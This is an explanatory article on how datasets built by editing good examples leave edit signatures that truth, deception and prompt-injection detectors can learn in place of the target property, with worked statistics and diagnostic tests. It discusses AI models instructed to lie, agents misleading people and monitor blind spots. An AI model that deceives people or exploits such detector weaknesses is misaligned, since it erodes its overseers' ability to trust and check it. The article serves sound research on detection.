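# Edit artifacts in honesty, deception and preference datasets: do detectors learn the property or the edit?

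## What is a dataset built by editing, and what is an edit signature?

Researchers who want software to catch false, deceptive or poor text usually train a classifier on examples labelled good or bad. Good examples are easy to collect. Many dataset builders make the bad ones by altering good ones, for example by changing a name, inserting a "not", or having a language model rewrite a passage so that it is wrong. A dataset built by editing is one whose bad examples were made this way. Because every bad example has been edited and no good example has, a classifier that only recognises edited text can score as well on the dataset as one that recognises falsehood.

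In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took a list of large cities and wrote one true and one false statement about each, labelled accordingly. The true statement for Baghdad is "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq", and the false one replaces Iraq with China. A researcher runs many such sentences through a language model, records the model's internal numerical values (its activations), and fits a classifier to separate true statements from false ones. Suppose the classifier does well on cities it has never seen, and someone then uses it to monitor a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot tells a customer that it has cancelled an order when it has not. That sentence is false, but it contains no city or country, and nobody made it by swapping a word. Whether the classifier flags it depends on whether it learned to detect falsehood from pairs like the Baghdad one, or only the oddity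 of a city appearing with the wrong country.

The false statement about Baghdad is an *edited negative*, an example of the unwanted class that someone made by altering a good example. The chatbot's falsehood is a *natural negative*, one that nobody constructed for a dataset. Falsehood is the *target property*, the property the classifier is supposed to recognise. An *edit signature* is any regularity the editing leaves behind that predicts the label without being the target property.

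The classifier in the example is a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector x by a weight vector θ and converts the result to a probability, p = σ(θᵀx), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the simplest version Marks and Tegmark use, θ is the average activation over the true statements minus the average over the false ones. θ therefore contains every average difference between the two groups, including any that the editing introduced.

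### Why builders edit

Natural negatives are scarce, at least for deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) open *Telling FIBS* with several recent incidents in which AI agents tried to mislead people, but they designed their dataset on the premise that models rarely deceive unprompted.

They are also hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a model prompted to play a secret agent guarding classified documents. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, the model falsely says they are, and it narrates its own rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist would. Whether it is deceiving anyone or writing fiction depends on its beliefs and goals, which nobody can read off the transcript. Smith and his co-authors think behaviour "in the wild" may be even harder to label, because more rival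 explanations fit it. Researchers who study human lies have a related problem. People are poor at telling lies from truths, so *UNIDECOR* (2023), which merges several collections of deceptive text, lists the lack of reliable labels among the field's main problems.

Even plain factual errors take a lot of work to label. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted a checker that compares a summary with its source article. They tried crowdsourcing, but the annotators agreed too little for their labels to be reliable. Earlier work they cite needed twelve annotations per example to reach an agreement coefficient of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. So they wrote rules that corrupt sentences automatically. The rule that introduces an error also supplies the label and marks the error's location, and each further example takes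 almost no extra work.

An edit also holds the subject fixed. If the true statements came from an encyclopedia and the false ones from gossip columns, a classifier could sort them by topic. It cannot do this with a *minimal pair*, which is two texts that differ only in a small edit and carry opposite labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets out of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labels, because they argue that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone. One of their pairs describes the same man as serving in the United States Army in the true version and in the Marine Corps in the false one. Editing therefore partly solves an older problem of the same kind by removing the differences the dataset's builder thought of, though it may also introduce a new one that the builder overlooked.

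### Kinds of edit

Most edits are small and mechanical, though language models now do some of the work.

- An entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid.
- A number swap changes a figure, as when Fasolino's "over 13,000 miles" becomes "over 3,000 miles". Some builders keep the new number plausible: *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) draws it from the same order of magnitude, so that 99 might become 74.
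- Negation adds or removes a "not". Kryściński and colleagues turn "Snow was predicted" into "Snow wasn't predicted". Negating a false statement makes a true one, so "The city of Baghdad is not in China" belongs with the good examples.
- A role reversal exchanges subject and object. In *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on errors in machine translation, the manager who contacted the client becomes the manager whom the client contacted.
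- An inserted claim adds something the original did not contain, for instance "Baghdad, which lies on the coast, is in Iraq".
- In a model rewrite, a language model fills a gap or rephrases a passage. *CLIFF* (2021), a method for training more faithful summarisers, blanks out the place where rescuers found a starving owl, and a model replaces Flintshire with "a field in South Yorkshire".
- A tampered response changes what an AI system appears to have said. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ask a model whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. Where it would have answered "indie games", they put praise of blockbusters in its mouth.

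The last item uses a *prefill*, which is text that someone places in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. Wang and colleagues do this in several ways, such as supplying roughly the first 25 words of an answer for the model to continue, or fabricating a whole earlier reply.

The altered text does not always get the bad label. The text-simplification set creates insertion examples by deleting a phrase from a genuine sentence and then swapping the two versions, so that the shortened sentence is treated as the original and the genuine sentence as the one with an insertion. Any awkwardness caused by the deletion therefore appears in the supposed original.

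Editing is also common in datasets that aren't about cities. Annotators for the fact-checking dataset FEVER altered claims drawn from Wikipedia. Builders of preference data sometimes damage a good response and pair the damaged version with the original. Developers use such pairs to train a *reward model*, which learns to score the preferred response in each pair higher, and then use its scores to train other models.

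### Four ways to obtain bad examples

Besides editing, builders can have bad examples written to order. UNIDECOR lists crowdsourcing among the ways researchers have obtained deceptive text. For example, a researcher might pay someone to write a glowing review of a hotel they never stayed in. Such a review has no truthful original, so there is no edit to detect, but it may still read as if someone made it up for pay.

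Builders can also get the model under study to produce the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues instruct or pressure models to lie, have them play deception games, or let a model continue a long transcript in which the assistant has behaved disreputably. Text is *on-policy* if the studied model generated it and *off-policy* if someone else wrote or altered it. These lies are therefore on-policy for the model that told them and off-policy for any other model that reads them.

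The remaining source is naturally occurring errors and lies, which somebody has to find and judge. For their test set, Kryściński and colleagues hand-labelled sentences that summarisation systems had produced.

| How the bad example arises | What fixes the label | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Edited: someone alters a good example | The edit | The edit signature |
| Written to order: a person or model composes it on request | The assignment | Signs of invention |
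| Elicited by instruction: the studied model produces it under a prompt that asks or pushes for it | The prompt, or a comparison with the model's answer without it | The prompt |
| Found in the wild: nobody set out to produce it | A judge, afterwards | Habits of the source or of the judge |

Strictly, the question of whether a detector has learned the edit applies only to negatives made by editing. Text written to order and lies elicited by instruction raise related questions, but a detector may fail on them for reasons unrelated to editing. The detector is meant to catch lies and errors that occur naturally.

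Real datasets mix these methods. In about three quarters of the rows in Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset, the builders took an existing conversation and appended a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". In the basic version, they also supplied the assistant's reply, either "Yes" or "No". Both classes are altered in this way. "Yes" is honest after a truthful answer and false after a deceptive one, and the reverse is true of "No", so neither word predicts the label. The alteration therefore does not create an edit signature, which would require it to correlate with the label.

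### Telling the signature from the property

Imagine a dataset of statements about 1,000 cities in 50 countries, with 300 of the cities in China, whose builder makes the false statements by picking each wrong country at random from the other 49. Then 300 true statements end in "China", but only about 14 false ones do. A classifier that looks only at the last word can call every statement ending in "China" true and be right about 95% of the time. Marks and Tegmark anticipated this and drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements. In this example, that raises the number of false statements ending in "China" to about 210, which makes the cue much weaker but doesn't quite remove it. Wu and Wei took a similar precaution in one of their sets, where Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote matched harmful and harmless requests. They tracked words that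 kept appearing on one side and made later pairs use them on the other.

These precautions address signatures the builder can identify. The general problem can be described with two variables. Let Y be 1 when a text is false and 0 when it is true, and let E be 1 when someone edited the text to build the dataset and 0 otherwise. If the builder edited all the false examples and none of the true ones, E equals Y in every row. In ordinary use, nobody has made such edits, so E is 0 for every text, whether true or false.

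The usual measure of a detector is its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random example it should flag higher than a random example it should leave alone. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector ranks the pair wrongly more often than rightly. Evaluators call the class to be flagged "positive", so an edited negative often counts as a positive in their tables. A detector that measured only E would have an AUROC of 1 on the dataset and 0.5 in use. Real detectors presumably fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from a high score on the dataset.

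An edit signature is one kind of *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not where people will use the detector. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give an example that involves no editing. A classifier looks for a diagnosis in doctors' notes from several hospitals. One hospital sees more of the condition and also formats its notes differently, so the classifier learns to rely on formatting marks and does worse at new hospitals. Feder, Keith and colleagues would ask whether the classifier's prediction changes if the hospital changes but the diagnosis stays the same.

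We can ask the same question about edited text by checking whether the score changes when someone edits a true statement and leaves it true. An example is replacing "Baghdad" with "Basra" in "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq". A *label-preserving edit* is a rewrite made by the same procedure as the edited negatives but with the label unchanged. Kryściński and colleagues do something close to this when they translate some sentences into another language and back and keep the label "correct". But their entity swaps occur only under the label "incorrect", so the paraphrases do not control for the swaps.

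A prompt that reveals the label is a different shortcut, though people easily mistake it for an edit signature. Researchers often train deception probes on pairs that contain the same statement, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) calls these instruction pairs. The statement has no edit signature because its wording is identical both times, but the instruction still reveals the label.

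A dataset can have the same problem even when nobody has edited the answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions once as a helpful assistant and once as, for example, a conspiracy theorist. The system prompt (the standing instruction at the head of a conversation) therefore predicts perfectly which answer is false. To remove that cue, they made a second version in which both answers appear under the conspiracy theorist's prompt, with the truthful one inserted by prefill, as if the model had written it there. But now only the false answer appears under the prompt that produced it, so a detector of out-of-place text would tend to label the truthful answer as false and the false one as true.

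The target property needs the same care, because an edit can produce a falsehood without producing a lie. Al Zami and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, count a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false. By this definition, "I do not know the answer" can be a lie or an honest denial, depending on what the model knows. Marks and Tegmark, who study only the truth of statements, set aside the case of a model that says Paris is in Egypt because it was instructed to answer wrongly. The statement is false, but the model has complied with a request. The swapped sentence about Baghdad is also false, but no model asserted it. A detector can therefore learn about falsehood from its label, but not yet about lying.

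## Why does an edit leave a trace that a classifier will use?

Anyone who has to make thousands of texts false soon starts reusing a few kinds of edit. A script can make only the edits its programmer wrote, and a paid annotator who finds that adding "not" works will probably add it again. Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that workers who rely on such patterns change only some of the words that bear on the label. The words these edits introduce become more common in false texts than in true ones.

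Suppose a dataset has 1,000 true texts and 1,000 false ones made by editing, and "not" occurs in 5% of the true texts and 35% of the false ones. Then 50 true texts and 350 false ones contain "not", so a text with "not" in it has a 350/400, or 0.875, probability of being false. A classifier that calls a text false if it contains "not", and true otherwise, labels 350 false texts and 950 true ones correctly, for an accuracy of 65%. If the edited texts are replaced with 1,000 natural falsehoods, of which 6% contain "not", the classifier labels only 60 false texts correctly along with the same 950 true ones. Its accuracy falls to 50.5%, which is close to chance, because almost all of its apparent skill came from the editor's habit of using "not".

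An accuracy of 65% might be too low to mislead anyone, but classifiers combine cues. If five words behaved like "not" and occurred independently of each other, a classifier that flagged any text containing at least one of them would be right about 83% of the time on the dataset and 52% on natural falsehoods.

Negation makes edits easy to detect in real datasets too. Some benchmarks show a model an image and ask it to choose between the genuine caption and an altered one. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of this kind, leaves out negation edits entirely because anyone could spot the altered caption by looking for "no" or "not". But Feder and colleagues warn that annotators who have to rewrite sentences without negation may find another shortcut.

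### When a single word predicts the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a general account of this. They describe a text as a list of features x₁, x₂, ..., each 1 or 0 depending on, for example, whether a particular word is present. In a *competency problem*, no single feature carries information about the label, so with two equally common labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i. They argue that language understanding is a problem of this kind. "Amazing" often appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in sarcastic reviews and judges it in context.

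They model a biased dataset builder as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source and, when feature i appears with the label y = 0, rejects the example with probability rᵢ. Among the examples that remain, the probability of y = 1 given the feature is 1/(2 − rᵢ). This is 0.5 with no bias and approaches 1 as rᵢ does. If y = 1 means "false", the figure of 0.875 for "not" corresponds to an rᵢ of 6/7. An editor who inserts "not" has therefore skewed the word's link to the label as much as a collector who discarded six of every seven true texts containing it. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate of the skew more precise but does not reduce it.

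To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions. If a feature occurs n times and a fraction p̂ of those occurrences carry a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the fraction expected by chance. For "not" in the example, p̂ is 0.875, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 400, so z is 15. The researchers tested about 28,000 words at once and therefore set a strict threshold, which works out at a z of about 5. Because z grows with n, mild skews in common words also count. In a dataset with two labels, a word that leans only 52 to 48 would cross that threshold after about 15,000 occurrences.

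Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many more words crossed the threshold than earlier analyses had suggested, including common words such as "for", "to" and "there". Trained models had learned the skews. When given single words on their own, a model assigned the matching label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher on average for the 50 most skewed words than for the 50 least skewed. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the one difference they report was 2 points. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are very unnatural, so these numbers may not reflect how much a word matters inside a sentence.

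Balancing every word across labels would not remove every spurious cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that models able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words, so those combinations should count as spurious too. But not every predictive combination is spurious. In a dataset about cities, "Shanghai" together with "China" predicts that a statement is true because Shanghai is in China, which is what the classifier should learn.

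Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes a related objection to Gardner and colleagues, using a toy language of reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" predicts praise, even though swapping in another dish wouldn't change the sentiment of any particular review. Changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment. For no part of the sentence to predict the label, reviewers would have to like every dish equally and use negation exactly half the time, and no real collection of reviews would meet those conditions. So a word with a high z is a candidate artifact, and somebody who knows the subject has to judge whether its correlation with the label will hold elsewhere.

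Inserting "not" into a true statement usually makes it false, so a good detector can't ignore the word. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats features of this sort separately because the label does depend on them. But how often statements containing "not" are false in the dataset doesn't carry over to other text, so a detector has to read the word together with the rest of the sentence.

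### Editing that removes a correlation, and editing that creates one

Researchers also use edits to repair skewed datasets, and Gardner and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. Their editor takes a random example from a biased dataset, changes it and relabels the result. For each feature i, eᵢ is the probability that the edit flipped the feature, and the edit sensitivity sᵢ is the probability that the label changed, given that the edited text contains the feature. If these are independent of each other and across features, the edited texts are free of the correlation between feature and label only when rᵢ = 0, eᵢ = 1 or sᵢ = ½. The first condition means the original dataset had no bias. The second would require adding every word to every text that lacks it, so in practice the edits must change the label about half the time.

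The reason is easiest to see for a word the editor leaves alone, so that eᵢ = 0. Their formula then reduces to

p(y′ = 1 | xᵢ′) = (1 − rᵢsᵢ)/(2 − rᵢ),

with primes marking the edited version. Take the skew of 6/7 from before. If the edits never change the label, the probability stays at 0.875. If they always change it, the probability becomes 0.125, which is just as informative in the other direction. If they change it half the time, the result is 0.5.

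Gardner and colleagues checked this against edits that an earlier project had made to two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity per word was 0.43, and almost every word in the edited questions fell within the range expected by chance. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

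A dataset of edited negatives resembles the IMDb case, but has the further problem that every edit runs from true to false. It also breaks the assumption of independence, since adding "not" is what changes the label. Gardner and colleagues warn that without independence, an editing procedure can easily introduce bias into a dataset that had none. A builder who makes true sentences false by inserting "not" introduces this bias by accident. Changing the label in half of the edits would not prevent it if "not" went only into the texts that became false, because the half has to hold for each word separately.

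### Probability, length and coherence

An edit can change a text's probability under a language model as well as its word counts. The model calculates this probability by multiplying the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The original writer chose each word to fit the others, but someone who swaps a word to make the sentence false chooses the replacement partly because it doesn't fit the facts, so it is often less probable. The swap can also lower the probability of later, unedited words that fit the original. For example, changing "Paris, on the Seine" to "Tokyo, on the Seine" makes "Seine" less probable.

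Edits made by crude rules leave obvious traces. Hsieh and colleagues found altered captions such as "olives and grapes inside a plate" in existing benchmarks. They tested two programs that had no access to the images, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, at least one of these programs beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text.

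For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues used ChatGPT to write fluent alterations and kept a subset on which the two programs no longer favoured either the genuine or the altered captions. Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, gave only the captions to a LLaMA language model and picked whichever caption it rated more probable. Where the edit had added an object or an attribute, this method chose the genuine caption 92% to 94% of the time, mostly because additions make a caption longer and each extra token multiplies the caption's probability by a number below one. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the log probability by the number of tokens, the score for added attributes fell to 52%, close to guessing.

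For added objects, however, it fell to 16%. The altered captions were usually more probable per token. Edited text is therefore not always less probable, but a classifier can use a consistent difference in either direction. The kind of edit also matters. When ChatGPT had replaced a word instead of adding one, the genuine caption had the higher total probability only 46% to 67% of the time.

The trace also depends on who wrote the original text. *DetectGPT* (2023), which presents a method for recognising machine-written text, reports that small rewrites of a model's own output tend to lower its probability under that model, while rewrites of human text may raise or lower it. The model's output already consists of words it rates as likely, so most changes make the text less likely. Editing a chatbot's answers may therefore leave a clearer trace in that chatbot's probabilities than editing an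 encyclopedia would. A probe meant to find lies could detect this difference in probability instead.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) swapped names, dates and numbers in 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia, with a median of eight swaps per paragraph. One version replaced each entity with a random one of the same type. The other applied a single mapping throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan". The false paragraphs were longer by an average of 28.1 characters under random swaps and 27.8 under the consistent mapping, or roughly three and a half characters per swap. Only 1% of pairs matched in length. Krestnikov doesn't explain the growth, but a likely cause is that frequently mentioned names are short, while a draw from a list of all names includes many long, rare ones.

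Random swaps also affect probability for a reason unrelated to truth. Suppose a model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, half of which is true and half false. If a paragraph has one true version and N equally likely false ones, the model gives the true version a probability of 0.5 and each false version 0.5/N, so the true version is more probable whenever N is at least 2. With eight names to swap and many candidates for each, N is very large. By Krestnikov's calculation, such a model would give the true version the higher probability in nearly every comparison without any preference for truth.

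Krestnikov trained small language models on these mixtures, and under random swaps they rated the true paragraph higher in 70% to 72% of comparisons. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that, since the benchmark to beat is close to 100%. Under the consistent mapping, there is only one false version, so chance is 50%, and the models scored 46% to 49%. A detector that relies on improbability might therefore do well on randomly swapped names but fail on false claims that many people repeat in the same form.

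Length can also differ between good and bad text when nobody has edited either. PHANTOM is a collection of questions about company filings, with faithful and hallucinated (unsupported) answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) found that its hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and its faithful ones 35.0. A language model wrote both sets to instructions, so this gap is a trace of how the answers were produced. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers also run longer in models' ordinary output, where no builder asked for an error. Length is a real, if crude, warning sign in that setting, but the gap may not be as large as in PHANTOM.

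### What a minimal pair cannot separate

Minimal pairs control for topic, because every word the edit left unchanged appears equally often in both versions and doesn't help predict the label. The words the edit added or removed, and any other changes it made, still differ between the two versions, so a classifier can use them.

Pairing removes the effect of topic but can't separate falsehood from editing. The simplest probe in *The Geometry of Truth* takes the difference between the average activations for true and false texts. Suppose, as a simplification, that a text's activation is the sum of a part t due to its topic, a part f that is present if the text is false, and a part e that is present if someone edited it. The true text in a pair has activation t and the false one has t + f + e, so subtracting the first from the second leaves f + e. More pairs would make the estimate of f + e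 more precise, but would not show how much of it is f and how much is e.

The gap is visible in a table of the four possible kinds of text.

| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| True | Genuine originals | Empty: label-preserving edits would go here |
| False | Empty: natural negatives would go here | Edited negatives |

A classifier that detects falsehood and one that detects editing give the same answer in both filled cells and disagree only in the empty ones. In causal inference terms, the dataset violates what Feder and colleagues call *positivity*, the requirement that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Here the treatment is editing, which false texts always receive and true texts never do.

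Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) call such data underspecified in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In one of their examples, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. It then does worse on patients who have not yet had treatment. Testing on held-out images from the same source cannot expose the problem, because any two classifiers that are nearly perfect on that source must agree on nearly all of it.

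An example of a combination missing from the training data can show which property determines the label. Lee and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, and note that the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would show whether to classify by animal or background. For edited text, the equivalent is a label-preserving edit or a natural negative, though one such example would not be enough to measure how much a real detector relies on each property.

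The data does not settle which rule to learn, so the choice depends on the learner's own tendencies. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple shortcut has a small L, so a complicated rule gives a shorter total only when N is large enough for its better predictions to offset its greater length. If recognising falsehood took 3,000 more bits to describe than spotting "not" and saved 0.1 bits per example, it would give the shorter total beyond 30,000 examples. But if a combination of edit traces predicts the labels just as well as falsehood does, the saving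 is zero and no amount of data will offset the extra length.

More training data can make a classifier more likely to rely on an edit trace. Marty and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with a coloured tint and a small watermark. As the training set grew, the networks switched from one feature to another, as the theory predicted. The watermarks predicted the label very well, but the networks needed many examples to memorise them, so those trained on small sets did not rely on them. Similarly, a classifier could ignore an intricate edit signature when trained on a few thousand pairs but use it when trained on a million.

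The shortcut is not inevitable, because the length L depends on what the learner starts with, and a probe starts with the activations of a language model trained on a great deal of text. If those activations already separate true statements from false ones along a single direction, falsehood may be as easy for the probe to learn as the presence of "not".

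## How can one tell whether a detector has learned the edit?

The most direct test is to score the detector on edited true texts and unedited false texts, the two kinds its dataset lacks. Suppose a researcher trains a detector on unedited true texts and edited false ones, then gathers 200 new texts of each of the four kinds and counts how many the detector flags as false. The figures in this table are invented.

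| Share flagged as false (invented figures) | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4% | 61% |
| False | 38% | 93% |

The detector's dataset covers only the 4% and 93% cells. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 94.5%. In use, it would be applied only to unedited text, and its accuracy on an equal mix of true and false statements would be 67%, because it would miss 62 of every 100 falsehoods. Editing a true text without making it false adds 57 points to the flag rate. Falsity adds 34 points in unedited text and 32 points in edited text. So the detector has learned something about falsehood, but most of the 89-point gap on its dataset comes from the editing.

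With 200 texts per cell, each of these differences could be off by about 7 points in either direction, so the gap between 34 and 32 is too small to interpret. The rates also depend on the researcher's flagging threshold, so it helps to compute an AUROC for pairs of cells as well.

The edited true texts have to come from label-preserving edits of the same kind and size as the falsifying ones. If the builder swapped eight names to make a paragraph false, swapping one name is too mild a control. To get a true statement with an inserted "not", the builder has to start from a false one. Natural, unedited negatives are harder to get, and they may differ from the edited ones in topic or length. Comparing true texts is cleaner because it uses the same texts before and after an edit.

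*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a test of this kind. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Researchers usually train probes to detect this on conversations that contain an attack, labeling the moment just after the agent reads the injected text as positive and other moments as negative. Kale and Vishwanath added a "clean twin" of each attack, the same moment without the injected text, and a harmless look-alike, an innocent notice in the attacker's formatting. In applications they had trained on, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes across six models.

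The same probes still ranked an attack above its clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned part of what they were meant to learn. Retraining with clean twins and look-alikes among the negatives, and some unformatted attacks among the positives, cut the flag rates to 17% and 11%. The usual evaluation did not show this difference, because the old and new probes both scored close to 1.

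### Rewriting twice

When a language model does the editing, there is another way to get a control. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to know how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute such as positive sentiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to reverse the sentiment, but it also corrected typos, so comparing originals with rewrites would mix the two effects. They therefore had the model rewrite the rewrite back again. For a response y that has the attribute, they compute

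δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where R is the reward model's score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite that sets the attribute to w. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so the typo corrections cancel.

A researcher could do the same with a falsehood detector by having a model make a true passage false and then true again, and comparing the detector's scores on the two rewrites. The method assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first assumption could easily fail here, because inventing an error is a different task from correcting one. The method also does not work for simple swaps, because changing "China" back to "Iraq" restores the original and leaves no rewritten true text to compare.

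### Baselines that see only part of the input

Other tests need no new texts. One is the partial-input baseline, in which a researcher removes part of every example, then trains and tests a new classifier on what remains. In fact-checking, for instance, the researcher might keep the claim and remove the evidence. If the classifier does clearly better than always guessing the most common label, something in the claims predicts the label.

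A single statement about a city has no second part to hide, but a researcher can discard the word order and train a classifier on word counts. Kale and Vishwanath used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no access to the words or the model's activations. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, but only 0.65 to 0.75 against clean twins. When a crude baseline nearly matches a detector, the detector's high score is little evidence that it has learned more than surface features.

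A dataset can still contain artifacts when a partial-input baseline fails. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that A with B meant "entailment" and A with F meant "contradiction". Neither code word reveals the label alone, so a classifier that sees only one sentence cannot exploit them, but one that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

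A similar pattern appeared in the real data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. A noun such as "camera" would be useless to a person, but the added noun let the classifier solve 15% of the examples that had looked free of artifacts.

A successful baseline also does not prove that a model given the whole input relies on the giveaway. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose examples that a classifier had got right from partial input or from word patterns. In the SNLI half of their 600 examples, they rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed and left the hypothesis unchanged. A model that ignored premises would keep giving the old answer and always be wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI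 was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when "neutral" became "entailment". A model based on word patterns was right 16% of the time overall. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are warning signs that a model might be ignoring the context.

Finding out whether a detector uses a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the output changes. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did this for judges, which are systems that read the log of an AI agent's run and identify the step where it went wrong. In one benchmark, the builders injected an error into each run, and by accident the agent's written reasoning stopped at that step in 310 of 311 logs. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels found the error 99.7% to 100% of the time. All the judges could have used the missing reasoning as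 a cue, but only the trained ones depended on it. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error and left the error unchanged, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the labels, fell by at most 9 points.

### Looking for the trace itself

A researcher can also train a classifier to tell edited texts from unedited ones while holding the label fixed, for example by using only true statements. Because the label doesn't vary, any held-out performance above chance has to come from the editing. This test requires edits that preserve the label, but not naturally occurring negative examples. If the classifier is a linear probe, it also gives a direction for editing in the model's activations, which the researcher can compare with the falsehood probe's direction.

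Whether edits seem detectable depends on the classifier. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three language models edit human-written documents and described each text by 14 measures of style, such as vocabulary diversity and sentence length. Neural networks trained to detect editing were much better at distinguishing edited text from human originals than linear classifiers using these measures. A researcher who used only the style measures might have concluded that the edits left little trace.

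Control tasks address a different problem, that a probe may be flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recognise parts of speech from a language model's activations, then trained the same kind of probe on a control task where each distinct word had a random tag. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

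*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution, because a probe can use activations that identify a word to recover its random tag. The paper's proposed method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

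Selectivity does not detect an edit signature, even where it works as intended. A linear probe that recognises inserted negations has learned a simple rule that fits the dataset's labels, so it would score well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Testing for a particular confound requires a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for position. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run, and states from earlier positions succeed more often. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

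The equivalent for edits would be to shuffle labels among texts with the same type of edit. If every swapped name in a dataset makes a statement false, all the texts with swapped names have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and the margin is zero whatever the probe has learned. The control is informative only if the dataset also includes edits that leave the label unchanged.

### An artifact-reliance score with a placebo

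*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) measures how far detectors of machine-written scientific text depend on a trace. In three collections of abstracts, the human texts kept the line breaks of their source files, while most of the machine-written ones were unbroken blocks. This difference came from how the builders prepared the texts, not from edits made to create the classes, but it left the same kind of shortcut. A classifier that used 27 surface measures and no word identities scored 0.951 to 0.997 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight.

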